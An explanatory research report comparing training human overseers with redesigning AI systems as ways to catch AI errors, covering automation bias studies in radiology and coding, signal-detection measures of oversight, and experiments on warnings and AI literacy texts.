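# Training the overseer or redesigning the AI: which makes human oversight more reliable?

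## Catching an AI's errors: the task and the two ways to improve it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, reviews the system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or stop them. For example, radiologists oversee software that reads scans, and programmers oversee agents that write code. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard it as perhaps the last safeguard against an AI's failures. Oversight protects people only to the extent that overseers catch the AI's mistakes, and in experiments they miss a great many.

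In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was an AI's output, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each group of radiologists chose the correct category. The groups' overall experience comes from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and their time reading mammograms comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

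| Group | Readers | Average experience | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Novices and veterans scored about the same when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the veterans did more than twice as well as the novices but still misrated over half the images.

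The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The radiologists never read the same images without a suggestion, so some of the fall may come from the difficulty of those 12 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. The top group also had only five people.

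Other studies have found that experience gives more protection against AI errors than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written case reports with AI risk estimates, some deliberately wrong. Early-stage residents chose the right management for the patient in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one, while advanced residents' results were nearly the same (90.7%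 and 89.3%). However, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in which senior radiologists still made a biased decision in about one manipulated case in six, even with heatmaps to explain the AI's output.

So the protection varies with the task, and these samples are too small to tell how much. An older and broader review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), is more pessimistic. It concluded that automation bias occurs in naive and expert users alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If that were true of every kind of training, there would be little reason to compare training with redesign, so the comparison depends heavily on what the training consists of.

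### Names for the ways oversight fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. For example, a radiologist who would have rated a scan as benign on their own might enter the AI's "probably malignant" without a second look.

Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. A control-room operator is complacent if they stop checking the gauges after a quiet month, even though the diagnostic aid gets one fault in twenty wrong. Light checking is reasonable when a system is nearly flawless. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, both centrally involving attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

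The resulting mistakes come in two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor changes a sound prescription because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment with prescribing software, found both. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no alerting software. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

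(Reports on mammography sometimes use the same two words for something else, calling any false alarm a commission error and any missed cancer an omission error. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists always had a suggested category in front of them, so those who followed a wrong one made a commission error in the human-factors sense, whichever way it pointed.)

The distinction matters because many experiments can detect only commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public, let participants revise their answers only after receiving a recommendation, so it couldn't test whether they would overlook a problem the AI had failed to flag. People may handle the two situations very differently. In a pilot study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), Yan Chen's group at the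 University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases with and without a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, they did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% unaided.

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. A programmer overrelies by merging faulty code from an agent and underrelies by rewriting its sound code out of suspicion. Both terms describe the outcome, not the cause, so an overseer who checks carefully and is still fooled has overrelied without any automation bias. Underreliance is often called algorithm aversion, and five radiology societies list it beside automation bias as a risk in *Developing, Purchasing,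 Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024). It may have lowered physicians' scores in a trial Sánchez describes. Physicians working through difficult written cases scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, though the trial did not test that explanation.

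### Four steps in catching an error

To catch an AI's error, an overseer has to look at the evidence that would reveal it, notice the error, trust their own judgement over the AI's, and act on that judgement.

The best support for separating them comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and was sometimes wrong. Each gauge stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and then showed for ten seconds, so the researchers could see whether someone had opened the two to four readings needed to verify most diagnoses. The results suggest that people make commission errors for different reasons. Some participants never opened all the relevant readings. Some opened them but took in nothing, which the researchers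 liken to looking without seeing. Others had the contradictory information but discounted it in favour of the aid.

Most errors seem to get through because people don't check all the necessary information, at least in tasks of this kind. Manzey and colleagues review two earlier experiments with a similar simulation, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Among participants who had checked everything necessary, only a minority followed it.

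A recent study of programmers points the same way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants resolved 28 of these defects and missed or failed to fix 43. The failures break down as follows:

- In 6 tasks the participant ran the supplied tests and nothing else.
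- In 23 the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5 the participant examined a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5 the participant produced output that exposed the defect and did not grasp what it meant.
- In 4 the participant recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 failures, then, the checks produced nothing that could have revealed the fault. Almost everyone did *some* checking, so the trouble lay in where they looked. Nor did they sense it: in 79% of the failed tasks participants put their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. (The researchers worked from visible actions, so they may have undercounted people who simply read the code.)

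Noticing is harder to isolate. Chen's group tracked their readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second with the AI than without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter, but their detection rate nearly halved. Averages over a whole image can hide a neglected area, but such a small change in gaze seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and either failed to notice it or dismissed it because the AI hadn't flagged it.

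Overseers trust their own judgement less when they think the AI is more accurate than they are. The inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch study gave the sham AI a median score of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own ratings two out of ten. An overseer who believes the gap is that large will defer to the AI even after noticing an error.

People may fail to act on an AI's error simply because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, though this might also have discouraged them from looking for errors. The residents studied by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues provide a cleaner hint that acting can fail separately from noticing. Among the early-stage group, a wrong estimate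 lowered the accuracy of the lesion rating by 19 percentage points and the accuracy of the decision about what to do for the patient by 32 points.

An intervention can affect one of these steps without affecting the others. A faster correction button, for example, does not help an overseer who has not noticed a fault. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. Participants did extra checking on about 91% of defective tasks both before and after seeing the results, but the share on which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. More frequent checking therefore cannot explain the gain, though growing familiarity with the tasks may account for part of it.

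### Training and redesign

Training changes what the overseer knows or does before the work starts. Redesign changes what the overseer meets during the work, which can be the AI's explanations, the review screen or the AI itself. Gaube and colleagues write that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Training aims at the overseer's capability and redesign mostly at the other two. Either can in principle reach all four steps:

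| Step | A training remedy | A redesign remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Drills with planted errors, meaning known mistakes put into practice cases | A screen that withholds the AI's answer until the overseer has recorded one |
| Noticing | Lessons on the mistakes this particular AI tends to make | An AI critic, a second model that points out possible errors |
| Trusting one's own judgement | Exercises with feedback on when the overseer is right and when the AI is | A display of how confident the AI is in each output |
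| Acting | Rehearsal of overriding and escalating | A correction that takes one click |

Proposals tend to mix the two. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests redesigning the system to show its confidence and training radiologists in how it reasons. He also wants radiologists to feel accountable for their decisions, which is neither redesign nor training. Gaube and colleagues would put much of that under organisation, along with staffing and the time allowed for review.

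Some remedies are hard to classify as training or redesign. A hospital might teach a checklist in a course and also show it on the screen beside every scan. A useful test is to imagine the overseer moving to a tool without the list. Any improvement that remains came from training, and the rest came from redesign. An experiment that gives both to the same group cannot separate their effects. Planted errors are also hard to classify when an employer adds them to live work, because the feedback teaches the overseer but the stream of cases has also changed. The same goes for the continuous performance feedback that Pascal Baltzer, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, recommended in an editorial on the Dratsch study.

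This report compares training the overseer with redesigning the AI by how much each improves the detection of AI errors, how long the improvement lasts, and what resources each requires. Detection here means the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity). The number of errors caught is not enough to measure this, because an overseer who becomes more willing to reject any output (a shift in criterion) will also catch more errors.

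How long an improvement lasts needs its own test because vigilance can fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the coding agent had visibly failed. Participants in another group, who had one correct task in between, resolved 1 of 11, though that group had only six people.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Every overseer, including each new one, must spend hours in training. A redesign may need to be built only once, but if it slows the review, it does so on every case, including the many in which the AI was right.

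## How to measure whether oversight has improved

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to oversight. A wrong AI output is the signal, and rejecting an output is the response. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. A count of caught errors mixes together sensitivity (how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones) and criterion (how readily they reject outputs), but signal detection theory gives a separate measure of each.

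### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that outputs look suspicious to the overseer to varying degrees. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. The overseer rejects every output that looks more suspicious than a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspiciousness of wrong outputs and that of correct ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the usual unit, the standard deviation. Researchers can't observe suspiciousness directly, so they infer the distance from the two rates:

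d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. Percentages under 50 give negative values, such as −1.64 for z(5%). An overseer who rejects the same percentage of wrong outputs as correct ones has a d′ of 0, whether that percentage is high or low.

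The criterion, c, describes where the threshold sits:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The value of c is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two averages. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to reject, and c falls as the overseer becomes more willing to reject.

Both formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. They also require someone to know which outputs were wrong. That is simple enough for a misread scan, but Langer and colleagues point out that for unfair outputs, researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits.

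### A worked example

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, and 20 of them are wrong. The overseer starts with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, d′ is about 1.39.

The employer then tries two remedies. One is a warning that the AI makes mistakes, which raises the hit rate to 60% but leaves d′ unchanged. The other is a better cue, perhaps a mark beside each claim that the AI's source documents don't support. This cue also raises the hit rate to 60%, and false alarms stay at 5%.

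| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct outputs rejected, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 | 8 | 49 |
| After the warning | 60% | 12.8% | 1.39 | 0.44 | 12 | 125 |
| With the better cue | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 12 | 49 |

The warning made the overseer more suspicious of every output, while the cue made wrong outputs easier to tell from correct ones. Counting only the errors caught would miss this difference and make the two remedies look equally good.

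(The cue also lowers c, even though the overseer rejects correct outputs no more often than before. This happens because c counts from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves move apart. It is safer to look at the two rates alongside d′ and c.)

The warning caught 4 more errors and led to 76 more rejections of correct outputs, or 19 for each extra error caught. Only 12 of the overseer's 137 rejections, about 9%, now concern a real error. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so raising the false-alarm rate by a few points adds many needless rejections. If the AI had been wrong 200 times in 1,000, the same changes in the catch rate and the false-alarm rate would have meant 40 more errors caught and 62 more needless rejections, or about 1.5 for each extra error caught.

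Whether 19 needless rejections are too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best threshold from those harms, how often the signal occurs, and the sensitivity of the person or device detecting it. If a missed error and a needless rejection are equally harmful, the overseer in the example should reject almost nothing, and would catch on average less than one of the 20 errors. If a miss means an untreated cancer and a needless rejection means two minutes of rechecking, the warning is well worth the extra rejections.

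Employers and developers may not be equally concerned about overseers rejecting too much AI output and rejecting too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act may give AI providers an incentive to push overseers towards rejecting too much, though it concedes that this may suit the purpose of oversight better than rejecting too little.

### Scoring responses to right and wrong advice

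Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions uses a different term, "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure it with two scores. Participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, and can then change their answer.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
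- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

They tested the scores in an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an RSR of 71.9% and an RAIR of 29.6%.

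Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice. The other score makes this doubtful, because the same participants also turned down 70.4% of the *correct* advice that contradicted them. They mostly stuck with their first answer, whatever the AI advised. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, the two figures give a d′ of about 0.04, which is almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. (This is only a rough guide, since the two scores come from different cases.)

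The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in work by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When wrong advice contradicted people's first answer, they rejected it 80% of the time, which looks like excellent oversight. But they also rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the two rates together give a d′ of only about 0.43. (Berger and colleagues call following correct advice a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

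Keeping the two scores separate also shows trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, so people accepted more of both the good and the bad advice.

RAIR and RSR have one serious gap as measures of oversight, because they leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. If both were wrong, the error goes through and neither score counts it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used this pair of scores and ten that used an older scheme, which counts such a case as overreliance. The older scheme suits oversight better, because an error that the overseer would also have made is likely to be among the hardest to catch. An ordinary hit rate over all wrong outputs also includes these cases.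 RAIR and RSR are more useful for measuring whether the advice changed someone's mind.

### Why accuracy, agreement and trust mislead

Sixteen of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can reveal little about how well overseers catch errors. If an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, one overseer might accept 30 answers, all correct, and reject the other 70, including all 30 errors. Another might accept 90 answers and reject 10, all of which were correct. The first overseer catches every error and the second catches none, but both end up with 60% accuracy.

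Overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. They simulated the procedure by recombining answers that people had already given. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice overall, but 11.9 points less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the gains from accepting more of its correct answers outweighed the losses from accepting more of its wrong ones.

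A shift in criterion can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. People who received an AI's recommendation were about as accurate as people who worked alone, but they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. Participants were looking for themes rather than AI errors, so the result does not show how many AI errors people would catch.

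A single reliance score that combines responses to correct and wrong advice has the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Such explanations may make people more productive without making them better overseers. For decisions with payoffs, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures how much people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little separately from how much they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

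The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that, when the AI is right 70% of the time, an agreement rate of 70% is compatible with final decisions that are anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate. People may also agree with the AI because they would have given the same answer anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a switch rate that avoids this problem by counting only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. However, the switch rate still combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones.

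Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of oversight. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), *Not All Trust is the Same*, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with an AI's help. Their reported trust in the AI correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with it (r = 0.25). Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the AI just as much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link, but people's stated reliance still explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. People who say they are more cautious after a training course may therefore still accept mostly the same advice.

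### Beating the AI and matching the human

To judge whether the overseer is worth having, we need to compare the person and the AI together with a baseline, because a higher d′ does not settle the question. A demanding standard requires the pair to beat the AI working alone. A more modest one, at least where the AI is stronger than the person, requires the pair to do no worse than the person working alone. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard than either, calling reliance appropriate only when the pair beats both.

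A human-AI pair can be more accurate than the human alone but no more accurate than the AI alone. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants in the groups that answered before seeing the AI's advice were 67% accurate at first. Final accuracy across the study was 73%, the same as the AI's, so a university could have dropped the reviewers without losing any accuracy.

The opposite happened to the participants in the hotel-review experiment who saw no explanations. They scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 50% of the time, so the pair beat the AI but scored slightly below the human alone, a difference that may be due to chance. The AI was right only half the time because the researchers had picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a model that was 86% accurate. Any experiment that inflates the AI's error rate in this way makes the AI easier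 to beat.

The demanding standard is very hard to meet when the AI is good. If the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example are yes-or-no answers, rejecting one means choosing the opposite. The AI alone is then 98% accurate, while the pair is 93.9% accurate at the start, 86.7% after the warning and 94.3% with the better cue. If the person alone would score 90%, the pair does better than the person with the cue and worse after the warning, but is well below the AI in both cases. To improve on this AI, an overseer with a 60% hit rate would have to keep false alarms below about 1.2%, which requires a d′ of about 2.5.

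That calculation counts all mistakes equally, and in many jobs a rejection leads to further review instead of a reversal. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A pair with lower accuracy can still score better on that measure if the errors it catches are the dangerous ones.

The comparison with the AI alone matters most when the overseer is there as a safeguard, because it shows whether the overseer has any effect. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. If people did the job before the AI arrived, the comparison with the human alone matters most. The Nottingham mammography readers failed that standard in the cases where patients most needed them, because they found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked with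 it than when they worked without it.

### What "reliable" adds to a higher average

Two teams of overseers can catch the same average share of errors and still give very different protection. If everyone on one team catches 60% of errors, while half of the other team catch 90% and half catch 30%, both teams average 60%. On the uneven team, whether an error gets through depends heavily on who is on shift. People can differ widely. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants switched answers 35% of the time on average when the AI contradicted their first answer, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. A remedy that improves the weakest overseers may therefore be more useful than one that raises the average by the same amount by improving those who were already good.

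Reliable overseers also have to catch the first error after a long run without any. An average over a session with many errors mixes that first error with later ones, which people encounter already knowing that the AI can fail. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to lose the benefit of that knowledge after a single correct task. Each participant can encounter a first error only once, so a proper test needs many participants.

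Testing oversight at realistic error rates requires reviewing many outputs. If people catch 12 errors out of 20 instead of 8, the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, researchers need roughly 95 wrong outputs in each condition, which at a 2% error rate means reviewing nearly 5,000 outputs per condition. Experimenters therefore raise the error rate. In Spillner and colleagues' study, for example, the AI was wrong on 4 cases out of 15. But people who meet an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so their hit rates may not carry over to work in which errors are rare.

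Getting better at catching one kind of error may not help an overseer catch another. An overseer who has practised spotting invented citations might be no better at noticing a wrong dose, and testing them only on invented citations would not reveal this. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, argues that good performance in an evaluation can rest on brittle strategies, and proposes measuring whether skill transfers to other cases, tasks and versions of the model. Redesigns need the same test, because a cue that exposes unsupported claims does not help an overseer catch a claim whose source is wrong.

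Finally, the improvement has to last for months, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Spillner and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes on average, and half of Benk and Miller's finished within 35 minutes. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have neglected how reliance develops over time, and 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. A test given straight after a course is likely to overstate the benefit of training relative to redesign, because people may forget the lesson within six months while the redesigned screen stays in place. The screen should also be tested again later, since people can learn to click past it.

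Regulators could require such tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts them with checklists, which might cover only whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but an overseer can satisfy every item and still miss most errors. Testing overseers on actual outputs would reveal this but cost much more. It also remains unclear how often to repeat the test, because an update to the AI or a change of staff could make the last result out of date.

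## Warning overseers and teaching them about AI errors

The simplest way to train overseers is to tell them that the AI makes mistakes. An employer can do this with a one-line warning, an instruction to verify every output, a lesson on automation bias, or a course in AI literacy, the ability to judge AI systems critically and use them well. Regulators also rely on informing overseers. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, note that under the AI Act, people who use a decision aid in a field such as health or justice need to understand how reliable it is and how it might be biased.

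### How telling could improve oversight

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that people who know what an AI system can and can't do will make better decisions about when to rely on it. For oversight, this assumes that overseers check too little because they overestimate the AI. Once they learn how often it fails, they should check more and catch more errors.

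Of the four steps in catching an error, warning overseers about AI mistakes most directly affects looking, because overseers who expect mistakes have a reason to search for them. A warning may do less for their trust in their own judgement. It might lower their opinion of the AI, but it would not help overseers who think poorly of their own accuracy, as the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch study did. It can help overseers act on an error if they also learn that their employer wants them to overrule the AI. It helps them notice errors only if it describes what the errors look like.

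A message such as "This AI is wrong 10% of the time" applies equally to every output, so on its own it shifts only the criterion, as in the earlier worked example. Sensitivity improves only if the overseer also gathers more evidence and can interpret it. A general warning should therefore work best when anyone who looks can see the error, and worst when spotting it takes knowledge the overseer lacks.

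### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey reached their pessimistic conclusion in 2010, long before chatbots, by reviewing experiments on automated and decision support systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The review traces both complacency and bias largely to attention, which may be why knowledge might not help. A pilot who is busy with the radio may know that a warning system can fail and still not look at the instruments.

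In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation, but not omission errors, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. One possible reason is that seeing a recommendation reminds trained people to check it, and they get no such reminder when the system is silent.

"Cannot be prevented" also sets a very high standard for training. A course that halved missed errors would not prevent automation bias, but it would still be useful to most hospitals. And a review can show only that the training tried by then had failed, so better training might still work.

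### Warnings and short texts

Several recent experiments compared people who received a warning or a short text with people who did not.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction to stay sceptical. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people each took part in one of four experiments. They sorted either geometric shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. They first worked alone, then in a later session saw suggested answers that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90%. Everyone heard beforehand that the AI was good but could make errors. One of the two groups also heard that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

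The results show that the sceptical instruction had almost no effect, although the paper's abstract says it worsened performance. Peters and Scharlau used d′ to measure how well people sorted the images, not how well they told wrong suggestions from correct ones. Between the two sessions, d′ rose by 0.85 with the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The sceptical group benefited slightly less from correct suggestions (a gain of 1.4 compared with 1.5), and wrong suggestions hurt the two groups about equally. Only one of the four experiments showed any benefit from the instruction.

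The paper also reports how often people accepted correct and wrong suggestions. The sceptical group rejected 55.8% of wrong suggestions and 14.9% of correct ones, while the other group rejected 54.0% and 14.1%. These rates give both groups a d′, a measure of sensitivity to the AI's errors, of about 1.2.

The instruction may have failed because it didn't make people sceptical. The two groups reported about the same levels of trust and distrust in the AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether scepticism would help, and more on how hard it is to create with a few sentences, especially in people who already know that the AI can err. Participants who reported more distrust tended to lose less from wrong suggestions but also to gain less from correct ones, which is the pattern expected from a shift in criterion.

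A longer text had a clearer but unintended effect. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their final school year to read one of two texts. The 19 in the intervention group read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read a brief general introduction. All the pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, and half of these answers were wrong.

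The pupils who had read about ChatGPT's limits accepted 48.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. But they also rejected 36.8% of its *correct* answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, and this difference was statistically significant. These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.37 for the pupils who had read about the limits, compared with 0.73 for the control group. With so few pupils and puzzles, the drop in sensitivity may not be real, but there is no sign of an improvement.

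Puppart and Aru doubt that the text just put pupils off ChatGPT, since that should have made them reject more wrong answers too. But pupils who read the text did reject slightly more wrong answers, and 36 pupils are too few to rule out a general rise in suspicion. There is clearer evidence that the text did not make pupils think for longer, as they took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide whether to use an answer, compared with 1.64 for the control group. The assumed process, in which knowledge leads to checking, seems to have failed at the first step. Perhaps the text told pupils little new, since they were no more likely than the control group to report having learned about ChatGPT's limitations.

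Even when the pupils rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they found it in only 22 of 69 cases. An overseer who can send a doubtful output to someone else doesn't face this problem, but one who has to correct it alone needs to know the subject, which a text about AI does not teach.

Warnings had better results in two of the three experiments by Vicente and Matute. Participants played doctors and classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended a classification for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on the ten with one particular mix of colours. The task was easy, so anyone who looked at the picture had a good chance of noticing the AI's errors.

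In the first experiment, participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong recommendations. Those who read that 80% were correct followed 20% of them, and those who read nothing about accuracy followed 29%. Only the first group did significantly better than the uninformed one, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated that warning with new participants and added a group that worked without the AI.

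The table compares these results with those of the other two studies. For the first tissue experiment, it includes only the groups that read either "20% wrong" or nothing about accuracy.

| Experiment | What the informed group received | Wrong advice followed: informed | Wrong advice followed: control | Correct advice rejected: informed | Correct advice rejected: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
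| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to stay sceptical | 44.2% | 46.0% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Puppart and Aru | Text on ChatGPT's limits | 48.7% | 55.9% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Vicente and Matute, first | "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, second | General warning | 17% | 30% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Vicente and Matute, third | General warning | 32% | 35% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

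In the first two tissue experiments, people caught more errors without rejecting noticeably more correct advice. This fits the idea that a warning helps when a second look is enough to reveal the error. But in the third experiment, the same warning as in the second, on the same task, had almost no benefit while the AI was on. On the pictures where the AI gave wrong advice, warned people using it made eight times as many errors as people without it, who misclassified only 4%.

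Vicente and Matute see a delayed benefit in the third experiment. After the AI was switched off, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of the critical pictures, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for people who had never had the AI. The unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. However, the comparison that would show whether the warning worked is between the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

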